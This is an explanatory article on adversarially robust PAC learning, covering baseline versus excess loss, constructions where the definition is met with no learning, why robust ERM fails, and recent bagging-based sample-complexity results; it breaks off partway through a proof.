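# When adversarially robust PAC learning is non-trivial: excess loss and baseline loss

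## PAC learning, excess loss and the adversarial version

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984 as a mathematical model of learning from examples. It concerns how many labelled examples a learner needs before it can label new ones about as well as the best rule in some reference set. Adversarially robust PAC learning concerns the same question when an adversary may alter each new input, within limits, before the classifier receives it. The usual example is an attacker who changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. As in ordinary PAC learning, the guarantee only compares the learner with the best rule in the reference set, so a learner can sometimes meet it without having learned anything.

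### The ordinary guarantee

Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and let the labels be 0 and 1. In an example from Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, the inputs are medical images, and label 1 means that the image shows a certain abnormality. A data distribution $D$ is a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. It fixes how often each image turns up and how often that image carries label 1 (two identical images may carry different labels). The learner does not know $D$. It receives a sample $S$ of $m$ pairs, each an independent draw from $D$, and outputs a classifier, that is, a function $h$ from inputs to labels. The risk of $h$ is the probability that it errs on a fresh pair:

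$$R(h; D) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y].$$

The reference set is called the hypothesis class, written $H$. It might contain all neural networks of a given architecture, or all rules of the form "label 1 if the reading is below $a$".

A distribution $D$ is realizable if some member of $H$ has zero risk on it. A learner PAC learns $H$ in the realizable sense if, for every error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there is a sample size $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ such that, on every realizable distribution, the learner's output has risk at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of a sample of that size. The definition needs $\delta$ because an unlucky sample may consist of one input repeated, and it needs $\varepsilon$ because even a representative sample misses some detail of $D$.

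A finite class shows where such a sample size comes from. Suppose $H$ contains 1,000 classifiers, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$, and the learner outputs any member of $H$ that makes no error on the sample. A member with risk above 0.05 gets a single random example right with probability below 0.95, and 231 in a row with probability below $0.95^{231}$, about 7 in a million. There are at most 1,000 such members, so the chance that any of them makes no error on the sample is below 0.01. In general, $\ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples suffice. The calculation assumes nothing about $D$ except that it is realizable.

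Realizability is a strong assumption, and the agnostic form of the guarantee drops it. The learner must now satisfy, on every distribution whatsoever and again with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(A(S); D) \leq \inf_{h \in H} R(h; D) + \varepsilon,$$

where $A(S)$ is the classifier that learner $A$ outputs on sample $S$, and the infimum is the lowest risk that members of $H$ attain or come arbitrarily close to. In his or her reading of the acronym, a student of the subject now has to take "correct" in a relative sense: it means the best possible loss in $H$, as Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a set of university course notes, puts it. An agnostic learner is automatically a realizable one, because the infimum is zero on a realizable distribution and the inequality becomes the old one. On all other distributions the bound on the learner's risk is only as good as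 the class.

### Baseline loss and excess loss

The agnostic inequality splits the learner's risk into two parts. The infimum is the baseline loss. Whatever the learner's risk adds to it is the excess loss:

$$R(A(S); D) = \underbrace{\inf_{h \in H} R(h; D)}_{\text{baseline loss}} + \underbrace{R(A(S); D) - \inf_{h \in H} R(h; D)}_{\text{excess loss}}.$$

Suppose the best classifier in $H$ misclassifies 30% of examples and the learner's output misclassifies 32%. The baseline loss is then 0.30, the total loss is 0.32, and the excess loss, which the PAC guarantee bounds, is 0.02.

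More data can reduce only the excess. The best agnostic bounds that hold for every distribution shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a learner whose excess follows that rate needs about four times the data to reduce it from 0.02 to 0.01 and lower the total from 0.32 to 0.31. With unlimited data the total approaches the baseline of 0.30, and getting below that requires a different class or a different task. Part of the baseline may come from noise in the labels, which no classifier can remove, and part from the limited range of classifiers in $H$. A richer class can lower the second part, but the learner then generally needs more examples to keep the excess small.

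### VC dimension

The count $|H|$ is useless for an infinite class, so the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces it as the measure of size. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension of $H$ is the largest number of points that $H$ can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest number.

The threshold classifier $h_a$ on the real line gives label 1 to every $x$ below $a$ and label 0 to the rest. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it $a$ falls. For two points $c_1 < c_2$, no threshold gives $c_1$ the label 0 and $c_2$ the label 1, because a threshold that labels a point 0 also labels everything to its right 0. So the class of thresholds has VC dimension 1, although it has infinitely many members. Intervals on the line have VC dimension 2, and axis-aligned rectangles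 in the plane have VC dimension 4. The number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension, since a suitable family of sine waves with a single adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension matters because the labels of some points in a shattered set place no constraint on the labels of the rest. Suppose $H$ shatters $2m$ points and the learner gets only $m$ examples. Make all $2m$ points equally likely and label each by a coin flip. Whatever the labels, some member of $H$ fits them perfectly, so the distribution is realizable. But the sample misses at least half of the points, and the learner can only guess their labels, so its risk averages at least $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ over the coin flips. Hence at least one labelling gives an expected risk of $\tfrac14$ or more. From this Sutherland derives that on some realizable distribution the learner's risk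 exceeds $\tfrac18$ with probability at least $\tfrac17$. The bad distribution depends on the learner and on $m$. If the VC dimension is infinite, there is one for every $m$, so no sample size works for all distributions.

The converse also holds, so a class is PAC learnable, in the realizable or the agnostic sense, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. With VC dimension $d$, the optimal sample size is of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ in the realizable case and $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic case. The condition does not involve the baseline loss, so a class of VC dimension 1 is learnable even if every member predicts the data poorly.

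### Adding the adversary

The robust theory adds a perturbation set $U(x)$ for each input $x$, containing the inputs that the adversary may substitute for $x$ at test time. For images, the standard choice is all images in which every pixel lies within some small distance $\gamma$ of its original value, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) require only that $U(x)$ be nonempty in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*.

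The robust loss of $h$ on a pair $(x, y)$ is 1 if $h$ gives some $z$ in $U(x)$ a label other than $y$, and 0 otherwise. The label to match is always that of the original $x$. Averaging over the distribution gives the robust risk:

$$R_U(h; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[h(z) \neq y]\Big].$$

A small example shows how robust risk differs from ordinary risk. Let $x$ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 if $x < 0.5$ and label 0 otherwise, and let the adversary shift any input by up to 0.1. The threshold classifier at 0.5 has ordinary risk 0. But the adversary can move $x = 0.45$ to 0.52, which the classifier labels 0 instead of 1. The adversary can cause an error in this way for all inputs within 0.1 of the threshold, so the robust risk is 0.2.

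The learner trains on a clean sample, and the adversary alters only the inputs that arrive after training. This problem therefore differs from learning on corrupted training data.

Montasser and colleagues define learnability through the number of examples that a learner needs. In the agnostic setting, for given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the sample complexity $M_{AG}(\varepsilon, \delta; H, U)$ is the smallest $m$ for which there exists a learning rule $A$ such that, for every distribution $D$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over a sample $S$ of $m$ independent draws from $D$,

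$$R_U(A(S); D) \leq \inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) + \varepsilon.$$

If no such $m$ exists, the sample complexity is infinite. The class $H$ is robustly PAC learnable in the agnostic setting with respect to $U$ if $M_{AG}(\varepsilon, \delta; H, U)$ is finite for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

The realizable definition differs in two places. The distribution $D$ ranges only over those on which some $h^*$ in $H$ has $R_U(h^*; D) = 0$ (the robustly realizable distributions), and the inequality becomes

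$$R_U(A(S); D) \leq \varepsilon.$$

The uniform distribution in the example above is realizable by thresholds in the ordinary sense but not robustly realizable at a shift of 0.1, because an adversary can move inputs near any threshold that separates the labels to the other side of it. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, both definitions reduce to ordinary PAC learning.

The definition first fixes the class $H$ and the perturbation set $U$, and the sample complexity may depend on both. Next come $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then the sample size and the learning rule, and finally the distribution $D$. The learner's designer can therefore tailor the rule to $U$ (in the current formulation by Hanneke and Shaeiri, the learner explicitly knows $U$), but must choose the rule and the sample size without knowing $D$. Some theorems cover every perturbation set. For example, finite VC dimension also suffices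 for robust learning, with a sample size that Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced to linear in that dimension. These theorems apply the definition to each $U$ separately, and the learner still knows $U$.

In the adversarial version, the baseline loss is the infimum of the robust risk over $H$. It varies with $D$ and $U$. The agnostic definition must hold for every distribution $D$, but it bounds only the excess loss, by $\varepsilon$, and places no upper bound on the baseline.

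A proper learner must output a member of $H$, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of $H$. Sutherland's definition of ordinary PAC learning requires a proper learner, and the definition in Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), allows an improper one. The same classes are learnable under both definitions, because picking the member of $H$ with the fewest training errors already works. The robust counterpart of that rule is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the member with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. RERM is the formal version of adversarial training, the most common practical defence, and it can fail on classes that an improper learner can learn.

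An improper learner can also have negative excess loss. For example, if the baseline is 0.30, it might output a classifier from outside $H$ whose robust risk is 0.28. The definition allows this but does not require it, so the guarantee only bounds the robust risk by the baseline plus $\varepsilon$.

### Trivial loss and edge

Whether a baseline of 0.30 is good or bad depends on what a learner could achieve by ignoring the input. Consider the classifier that outputs the same label $c$ everywhere. Replacing $x$ by any $z$ in $U(x)$ leaves its output at $c$, so for a non-empty perturbation set

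$$\sup_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[c \neq y] = \mathbf{1}[c \neq y], \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad R_U(c; D) = P[y \neq c].$$

A constant classifier's adversarial risk does not depend on the perturbation set. It is the same whether the adversary can change nothing or can replace any input with any other.

The trivial loss is the robust risk of the better of the two constant classifiers. With two labels, it equals the frequency of the rarer one, so it is at most 0.5 and can be estimated by counting labels. The edge is the trivial loss minus the baseline loss. The term comes from boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, and where the edge is how much a weak classifier beats guessing. In the threshold example, the labels are balanced, so the trivial loss is 0.5. No threshold has a robust risk below 0.2, so the edge is 0.3. The edge cannot be negative if $H$ contains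 both constant classifiers. Otherwise, it may be negative, because the best classifier in $H$ may do worse than a constant one.

The amount by which a learner beats the better constant follows at once:

$$\text{trivial loss} - \text{learner's robust risk} = \text{edge} - \text{excess loss}.$$

The earlier learner, with baseline loss 0.30 and excess loss 0.02, has a loss of 0.32. If the rarer label makes up half of the data, the edge is 0.20 and the learner beats the constant classifier by 0.18. If the rarer label makes up 30% of the data, the edge is zero and the learner does slightly worse than the constant classifier. The excess loss is 0.02 in both cases, so an agnostic guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ holds in both. On a robustly realizable distribution, the baseline loss is zero and the edge equals the whole trivial loss, so any learner with $\varepsilon$ below the frequency of the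 rarer label must beat the constant classifier. The agnostic definition does not require the edge to be larger than $\varepsilon$.

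## How a learner can meet the definition and learn nothing

When the edge is zero, a learner satisfies the agnostic definition by outputting the better constant classifier. The edge may just happen to be zero on one particular distribution, but a perturbation set can be so large that the edge is zero or negative on every distribution. A learner can then meet the definition without looking at the inputs, and in some cases without any data.

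The simplest set of this kind is $U(x) = X$ for every $x$, which lets the adversary replace any input with any other. The 2019 definition by Montasser and colleagues permits this because it rules out only empty perturbation sets.

### An adversary who can submit any input

Let $H$ contain the two constant classifiers and, besides them, any others. Take a member $h$ that is not constant. It gives some input $z_0$ the label 0 and some input $z_1$ the label 1. When an example with label 1 arrives, the adversary submits $z_0$, and when an example with label 0 arrives, the adversary submits $z_1$. Either way $h$ errs, so its robust risk is 1 on every distribution, however accurate it is on unaltered inputs. The constants do better. If $p$ is the frequency of label 1, then

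$$\inf_{h \in H} R_U(h; D) = \min(p, 1-p),$$

which is the trivial loss. The edge is therefore exactly zero on every distribution.

The learner now only has to find the more common label, so it can output the constant classifier for the majority label in the sample. If the sample majority is wrong, the excess loss is $|2p - 1|$. If $|2p - 1|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, either constant classifier is good enough. If it is larger, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value) limits the probability of a wrong majority to $e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. So $2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice, or 3,685 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. This number doesn't depend on the inputs or the size of $H$. If the learner knows in advance that the two labels are equally common, it needs no data, because both constant classifiers have robust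 risk 0.5 and no member of $H$ has a lower robust risk.

Suppose the inputs are medical images, 5% of them show an abnormality, and $U(x)$ contains all images. The learner outputs a classifier that labels every image "no abnormality". Its robust risk is only 0.05 and its excess loss is zero, but a doctor cannot use it to identify which patients have an abnormality.

Without the constants in $H$ things get worse. Let the inputs be vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and let $H$ be the halfspaces through the origin: for each nonzero vector $w$, the classifier $h_w$ gives label 1 to $x$ if $w \cdot x > 0$ and label 0 otherwise. Every $h_w$ gives $w$ itself the label 1 and $-w$ the label 0. So no member is constant, and by the argument above every member has robust risk 1 on every distribution. The baseline loss is 1, and the agnostic inequality becomes

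$$R_U(A(S); D) \leq 1 + \varepsilon,$$

which holds for any output whatsoever, since no risk exceeds 1. The learner may return a halfspace that it fixed before seeing any data, or one that misclassifies every clean example. In the 2019 definition the sample size $m$ may be 0, so halfspaces through the origin are formally robustly PAC learnable from no examples, and by a proper learner at that. The edge is $-0.5$ or lower. An improper learner could output a constant and bring the robust risk down to 0.5 or less, but nothing in the definition obliges it to.

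Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give an example with the same perturbation set, where the input space is infinite and $H$ consists of all functions from inputs to labels. $H$ has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable in the ordinary PAC setting. Against the all-powerful adversary, however, a single example is enough in the realizable case. A function with zero robust risk must be constant, so on a robustly realizable distribution every example has the same label (with probability 1). The learner predicts the label of its one example everywhere and has zero robust risk.

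One example is enough only in the realizable case. If 60% of examples have label 1, a single example has label 0 with probability 0.4, and the learner then outputs the constant 0, which has robust risk 0.6 against a baseline of 0.4. In the agnostic case the learner has to count labels as before, and the same sample size suffices because that calculation did not involve $H$.

The 2022 paper used the example to show that robust learnability does not require finite VC dimension, and so the sample-size bounds of the time, which grew with the VC dimension, could be far too pessimistic. The criticism of the definition goes beyond that point, but it follows from the definitions alone.

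### Few examples do not always mean an empty guarantee

Unlike in these constructions, a guarantee can be meaningful even when the learner needs little or no data. The 2022 paper gives a less extreme example, in which the inputs are vectors with infinitely many coordinates, $H$ is again the halfspaces through the origin, and the adversary may change every coordinate except the first $d$. The VC dimension is infinite here too. The learner can discard the coordinates the adversary controls and learn a halfspace in the remaining $d$, which takes on the order of $d$ examples. If a halfspace in those $d$ coordinates predicts the labels well, the result is a useful robust classifier. When $d = 0$, the adversary controls every coordinate, and every halfspace has robust risk 1.

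In another construction by Montasser and colleagues, a learner can find a good classifier without any data. The inputs come in triples. Every member of $H$ gives $x_n^+$ the label 1 and $x_n^-$ the label 0, but the members differ on a third input $z_n$. For each $n$, the adversary can turn exactly one of $x_n^+$ and $x_n^-$ into $z_n$. Together, $H$ and $U$ determine the right label for $z_n$, so a learner that knows both can give $z_n$ the label of whichever input can become it. This learner has zero robust risk on every robustly realizable distribution. If the two labels are equally common, the trivial loss is 0.5, so the edge is also 0.5. A learner that knows $U$ only at its training inputs fails on the same problem, because for any sample size, some choice of $U$ gives it an expected robust risk of at least 1/6.

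Sample complexity alone does not distinguish the halfspaces under the all-powerful adversary from the triples. Both need zero examples, but the edge is at most $-0.5$ in one problem and can be as high as 0.5 in the other.

### Assuming realizability

The realizable definition has to hold only on robustly realizable distributions, and a large perturbation set removes most or all of them. A learner can therefore meet the definition and learn nothing, even though the inequality has no baseline term.

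When $U(x) = X$ and $H$ contains both constants, a distribution is robustly realizable exactly when only one label occurs. The trivial loss is then zero, so no learner can beat the better constant.

If $H$ is the class of halfspaces through the origin, every member has robust risk 1 on every distribution, so no distribution is robustly realizable. The definition requires a robust risk of at most $\varepsilon$ only on robustly realizable distributions, so every learner satisfies it, even with no samples. A class can therefore be robustly PAC learnable in the realizable case even though none of its members is robust on any distribution. Theorems that hold for every perturbation set, such as the recent bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri, cover these cases as well as the useful ones.

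### A one-bit adversary can be enough

An obvious objection is that nobody defends a classifier against an adversary who can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. Yet for some classes a very weak adversary has the same effect. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider inputs that are strings of $n$ bits, of which the adversary may flip a limited number. One of their examples is the class of parity functions. A parity function adds up a chosen subset $I$ of the bits and outputs whether the sum is odd or even:

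$$f_I(x) = b + \sum_{i \in I} x_i \mod 2,$$

where $b$ is 0 or 1. Flipping any one bit in $I$ changes the output. An adversary who may flip a single bit can therefore make any parity with a nonempty $I$ err on every example, even when that same parity generated the labels. If $I$ is empty, the function is constant. So the whole class consists of two constants and a large number of functions with robust risk 1, exactly as in the first construction, although the adversary now controls one bit out of $n$.

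Gourdeau and colleagues object to the robust loss. They find it odd that a function can have positive risk against labels it generated itself, and they use a different loss for the rest of their paper. They also point out that, on a bounded input space, only a constant function can have zero robust risk once the adversary's budget is large enough. Their remarks are not about the comparison with the best member of $H$, but the parity example is an equally good objection to that comparison.

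### What the definition is for

The best reply to the criticism is that the definition is meant to cover only excess loss. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) first prove that a stronger adversary can never lower the baseline loss. If a second adversary can make every substitution that the first can, it can cause every error that the first can, so each hypothesis's robust risk is at least as high against it. They then ask only how the adversary affects the excess loss. Learning theorists call the baseline the approximation part of the problem and the excess the estimation part. More data reduces only the excess, so there is good reason for a definition of sample complexity to leave out the baseline.

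Their analysis also explains why the constructions need so little data. For each classifier $h$ they define a corrupted version:

- it outputs 1 at $x$ if $h$ gives label 1 to all of $U(x)$;
- it outputs 0 at $x$ if $h$ gives label 0 to all of $U(x)$;
- it outputs a special third value, which always counts as an error, if both labels occur in $U(x)$.

The robust risk of $h$ equals the ordinary risk of its corrupted version, so learning $H$ against the adversary amounts to learning the class of corrupted versions without one. When $U(x) = X$, all halfspaces through the origin have the same corrupted version, which errs everywhere, so learning them requires no examples. Under the same adversary, if $H$ contains both constants and at least one other classifier, the corrupted class consists of the two constants and the classifier that errs everywhere, which never has lower risk than either constant.

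A formula in the same paper makes the effect quantitative. The adversarial VC dimension is the VC dimension of the corrupted class, measured by the patterns of errors that its members can make, and it controls the number of examples in Cullina and colleagues' upper bound. Take all halfspaces in $\mathbb{R}^d$, now including those that do not pass through the origin, and an adversary who may add to $x$ any vector from a fixed set $B$ (closed, convex and symmetric about the origin). The adversarial VC dimension is then

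$$d + 1 - \dim(V_B),$$

where $V_B$ is the largest linear subspace inside $B$. If $B$ is bounded, $V_B$ has dimension zero and the result is $d + 1$, the same as without an adversary. But each further direction in which the adversary can move the input without limit takes 1 off the total. In 100 dimensions it falls from 101 to 1 as the adversary goes from bounded changes to unlimited ones. The problem becomes easier in the sense of sample complexity, while the baseline loss can only go up.

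This reply is a sound defence of the sample-size theorems, which concern how much data a learner needs to do about as well as the best member of $H$. In the constructions, the correct answer is "very little" or "none". But the reply does not support the everyday reading of "robustly learnable", which is that such a class contains, or leads to, a robust classifier.

### The comparison with coin-flip labels

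Ordinary agnostic PAC learning has the same feature. Set $U(x) = \{x\}$, so that the adversary can do nothing, and let the label of each input be a fair coin flip. For any classifier $h$ and any input $x$,

$$P[h(x) \neq y \mid x] = \tfrac12,$$

so every classifier, inside $H$ or outside it, has risk 0.5. The baseline is 0.5, any output has zero excess loss, and the learner meets the definition with nothing to learn. No guarantee that covers all distributions can avoid this, because a definition that demanded low risk on coin flips would be one that no learner could satisfy. Ordinary PAC learning even has its own case of learning without data: a class with a single member is learnable from zero examples, and where the labels are always the opposite of what that member predicts, its risk is 1.

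One difference between ordinary and adversarial learning is how many distributions the problem affects. In ordinary learning, suppose $H$ has any non-constant member $h$. Choose an input $x_0$ that $h$ labels 0 and an input $x_1$ that $h$ labels 1, and let $D$ produce each of them half the time with the label that $h$ gives it. Then $h$ has zero risk, the trivial loss is 0.5, and the edge is 0.5, so the guarantee is substantial on this $D$ even though it is empty on coin flips. When $U(x) = X$, no class has such a distribution.

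By the same reasoning, for any $H$ and $U$, the edge is positive on some distribution if and only if some $h$ in $H$ gives label 0 to all of $U(x_0)$ and label 1 to all of $U(x_1)$, for some pair of inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$. If such an $h$ exists, the edge is 0.5 on the distribution that produces $(x_0, 0)$ and $(x_1, 1)$ with probability 1/2 each. Otherwise, every $h$ in $H$ has at least one label that it never gives to a whole perturbation set. If that label is 0, the adversary can make $h$ err on every example with label 0, so $h$'s robust risk is at least the frequency of label 0, which is at least the trivial loss. The same argument applies if the label is 1, so no member of $H$ beats the better constant on any distribution.

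Threshold classifiers pass this test against shifts of up to 0.1, because the threshold at 0.5 labels every point the adversary can reach from 0.2 as 1 and every point it can reach from 0.8 as 0. Parities fail it even if the adversary can flip only one bit. So the objection that there is nothing to learn on any distribution applies to parities but not to thresholds. A pair that passes can still have zero edge on a particular distribution, as thresholds do in the earlier uniform example once the shift reaches 0.25. The same is true of an ordinary class when the labels are coin flips.

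A second difference is that the modeller chooses $U$, whereas coin-flip labels are a fact about the data. In the threshold example, the labels are perfectly predictable from the clean inputs, and enlarging $U$ is enough to raise the baseline from 0 to 0.5. This difference is limited, because in ordinary learning the modeller also chooses which features to record. Someone who records nothing about each patient can only choose between the two constant predictions, just like someone who sets $U(x) = X$. But with no features, the modeller can see the failure from the ordinary error rate. In the robust problem, a classifier may fit the clean sample perfectly and have zero ordinary risk, so the modeller sees the failure only by computing the robust loss.

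The third difference is that enlarging the class may not bring the baseline below the trivial loss. In ordinary learning with noise-free labels, a richer class can lower the baseline, and adding the function that generates the labels lowers it to zero. In the 2022 example, $H$ already contains every function, yet the baseline still equals the trivial loss. Adding the constants to the halfspaces through the origin lowers their baseline from 1 to the trivial loss, but no further addition helps. No class can have a baseline below the adversarial Bayes risk, which is the lowest robust risk of any classifier. Ordinary learning has such a floor too, but it is above zero only when the labels are noisy. In the robust problem the floor can be 0.5 even without noise, and with $U$ fixed, neither more data nor a larger class will lower it.

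## Why finite VC dimension is enough under every perturbation set

If a class has finite VC dimension, then for every perturbation set some learner brings the excess loss below any $\varepsilon$, even when the adversary raises the baseline loss to 0.5 or more. According to the latest results, this learner needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning needs in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The learner may have to be improper, because RERM can fail even when the baseline loss is zero.

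### How RERM fails on a class of VC dimension 1

In ordinary learning, choosing the member of $H$ with the fewest training errors works because a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of every member's risk at once, a property called uniform convergence. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues showed that uniform convergence can fail for the robust risk, and that RERM and every other proper learner can then fail too.

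One instance of their construction uses 300 inputs whose perturbation sets are infinite and do not overlap. The class has one classifier for each way of choosing 100 of these inputs. That classifier gives the label 0 to one point in each chosen input's perturbation set and the label 1 to everything else, including all 300 inputs. The 100 points labeled 0 are the classifier's weak spots. Together they form its signature, and no point belongs to two signatures.

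This class has VC dimension 1. To shatter two points, it would need a classifier that labels both 0, so both would have to be in the same signature. It would also need a classifier that labels only the first 0, which would put the first point in a second signature.

The members' robust errors vary much more than their labels. All members agree on the 300 clean inputs, but for every choice of 100 of those inputs, some member makes robust errors on exactly those 100. Because the signatures are disjoint, knowing how one classifier behaves where it is vulnerable gives no information about where another is vulnerable.

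Each choice of 200 of the 300 inputs gives a distribution in which those 200 are equally likely and all have the label 1. The classifier whose weak spots lie near the other 100 inputs has zero robust risk, so the distribution is robustly realizable. A proper learner that gets 100 examples has to output a classifier with 100 weak spots, and it does best to put them near inputs it has not seen. But at least 200 inputs are unseen, at least half of these belong to the distribution, and the examples give no information about which ones. On average over the choice of the 200 inputs, at least 50 of the weak spots therefore lie near inputs in the distribution, so the average robust risk is at least 50/200, or 0.25. From this average, Montasser and colleagues derive that, on at least one of these distributions, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

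RERM cannot avoid this problem, because every classifier without a weak spot near a training example has zero robust training error. If the 100 examples are all different, one of those classifiers has a robust risk of 0.5.

More data would help with 300 inputs, but the same construction works with $3m$ inputs against a learner that has $m$ examples. Montasser and colleagues combine one copy for every $m$ into a single class. The classifiers of each copy label the inputs of all other copies 0, so they are useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

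These hard distributions contain only the label 1. The constant classifier 1, which is not in $H$, has zero robust risk on all of them, so the trivial loss and the edge are both zero. As stated, the theorem therefore shows only that proper learners can do worse than a constant classifier. But proper learning can also fail when the edge is large. Suppose we add one more input, with label 0, that makes up half of the data, and every member of $H$ labels that input's whole perturbation set 0. The VC dimension is still 1 and the distribution is still robustly realizable, but the trivial loss is now 0.5. A proper learner's average robust risk is still at least 0.125, half the earlier bound.

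The failure requires large perturbation sets. In the realizable case, if no $U(x)$ has more than $k$ points, a single call to RERM succeeds with about $d \log(k)/\varepsilon$ examples, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser credits this result to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. The signature construction implies that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid the factor $\log k$.

### Voting repairs the failure, at a price

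In the signature class, a majority vote of any three different classifiers has zero robust risk on the distributions above, although the vote is not a member of $H$. A point near one of the inputs lies in at most one signature, so at least two of the three classifiers label it 1.

The improper learner of 2019 extends this idea to every class of finite VC dimension $d$. In the realizable case it works as follows:

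1. It runs RERM on every subset of the sample of a certain size, which is proportional to $d$.
2. It lists all permitted perturbations of all training examples. There may be infinitely many, but the classifiers from step 1 are finite in number and so can only tell finitely many groups of them apart. One representative per group is enough.
3. It runs a boosting algorithm on this list. Boosting reweights the list again and again to favour the points that the chosen classifiers get wrong, and adds a classifier that does well on the new weights. At the end, at least 5/9 of the votes are right at every point.
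4. It thins the vote to a smaller number of classifiers that still has the right majority everywhere.

The vote now makes no robust error on the training sample, which by itself proves little. The guarantee for new data comes from the fact that a small part of the sample determines the vote. If $k$ of the $m$ examples are enough to reconstruct it, the other $m-k$ act almost like a test set, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robust risk is at most

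$$\frac{k \ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

For this learner, $k$ is proportional to $d \cdot d^*$, where $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in $H$ whose outputs form every possible pattern of 0s and 1s as the input varies. For halfspaces, $d^*$ is proportional to $d$. In general it is below $2^{d+1}$, and some classes reach $2^{d+1}-1$, which is 2,047 at $d = 10$.

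The 2019 theorem established that finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, but with a sample size that could be exponential in $d$. Nobody had shown that an exponential sample size was necessary, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether a linear one was possible.

### Montasser's answer: bagging

Two very recent preprints answer this question, one by Montasser in August 2026 and one by Hanneke and Shaeiri in September 2026. In both, the authors disclose that they developed ideas for the proofs with the help of language models. Hanneke and Shaeiri say they had their results before Montasser's paper became public. Both papers prove the realizable result, and their proofs differ, which is some reassurance that it is correct.

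Montasser uses bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s. The learner draws many bootstrap samples, which are random samples with replacement from the training data, runs RERM on each, and takes a majority vote. (Each bootstrap sample comes from a randomly chosen initial stretch of the data, a detail that serves to make the guarantee hold with high probability.) With $n$ examples from a robustly realizable distribution, the robust risk of the vote is at most of order

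$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

To see why a vote of RERMs can succeed where one RERM fails, suppose first that the adversary had to commit in advance to one substitute $\phi(x) \in U(x)$ for every input $x$. The learner would then face the ordinary problem of predicting $y$ from $\phi(x)$ with a class of VC dimension at most $d$. RERM is correct on all of $U(x)$ for each training example, including at $\phi(x)$, so ordinary theory bounds its error on new data. But a real adversary sees the classifier that RERM returned before searching $U(x)$ for a point that the classifier gets wrong.

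Against a large vote the adversary has less freedom. It needs a single point at which at least half of the voters are wrong. Consider all the classifiers that RERM could return on fresh samples from $D$. The fraction of them that err at a point $z$ doesn't depend on which sample the learner happened to draw, so the worst $z$ for each $x$ is a fixed choice after all, and the ordinary theory applies to it. Montasser obtains

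$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z \in U(x)} P_S\big[\hat f_S(z) \neq y\big]^2\Big] \leq c\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $\hat f_S$ is the classifier that RERM returns on sample $S$ and $c$ is a constant. By Markov's inequality, the inputs for which the adversary can find a point with half of the voters wrong have total probability at most $4cd/n$. The learner has only one sample and cannot draw fresh ones, so the rest of the proof shows that bootstrap samples are a good enough substitute.

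The number of voters is of order $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$, so the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which can be exponential in the VC dimension $d$, now affects the number of RERM calls instead of the number of examples. Montasser proves that this dependence cannot be avoided. For every $d$ and every sample size, there are classes of VC dimension $d$ with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ RERM calls has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though the distribution is robustly realizable. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three classifiers achieves the optimal rate.

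The case $d = 1$, where $d^* = 3$, shows the obstacle. After two calls to RERM, the learner has two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The construction contains two inputs, one with correct label 1 and the other with correct label 0. On both inputs, $f_1$ outputs 0 and $f_2$ outputs 1, so no rule for combining the outputs can separate them. A random relabelling of the input space prevents the learner from recognizing them in any other way. The two labels are equally common in these distributions, so the trivial loss is 0.5 and the edge is 0.5. The limit applies to learners that can access $H$ only through RERM, not to a learner that knows $H$ and exploits its structure.

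### A proof by counting subsets

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner, binomial bagging, runs RERM on each of the $2^m$ subsets of the $m$ training examples and outputs the majority label at every point. Equivalently, each voter is trained on a random subset that includes each example independently with probability $1/2$. The proof for the realizable case is short, and nearly all of it follows.

The proof bounds the number $q$ of leave-one-out errors, where example $i$ counts as an error if the vote formed from the other $m-1$ examples is not robustly correct on it. The claim is that $q \leq 60d$ for every robustly realizable sample, whatever its size and whatever the perturbation set.

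For each failure $i$, we fix one witness $z_i$, a point in $U(x_i)$ that the vote without example $i$ mislabels. Let $h_J$ be the classifier that RERM returns on the subset $J$.

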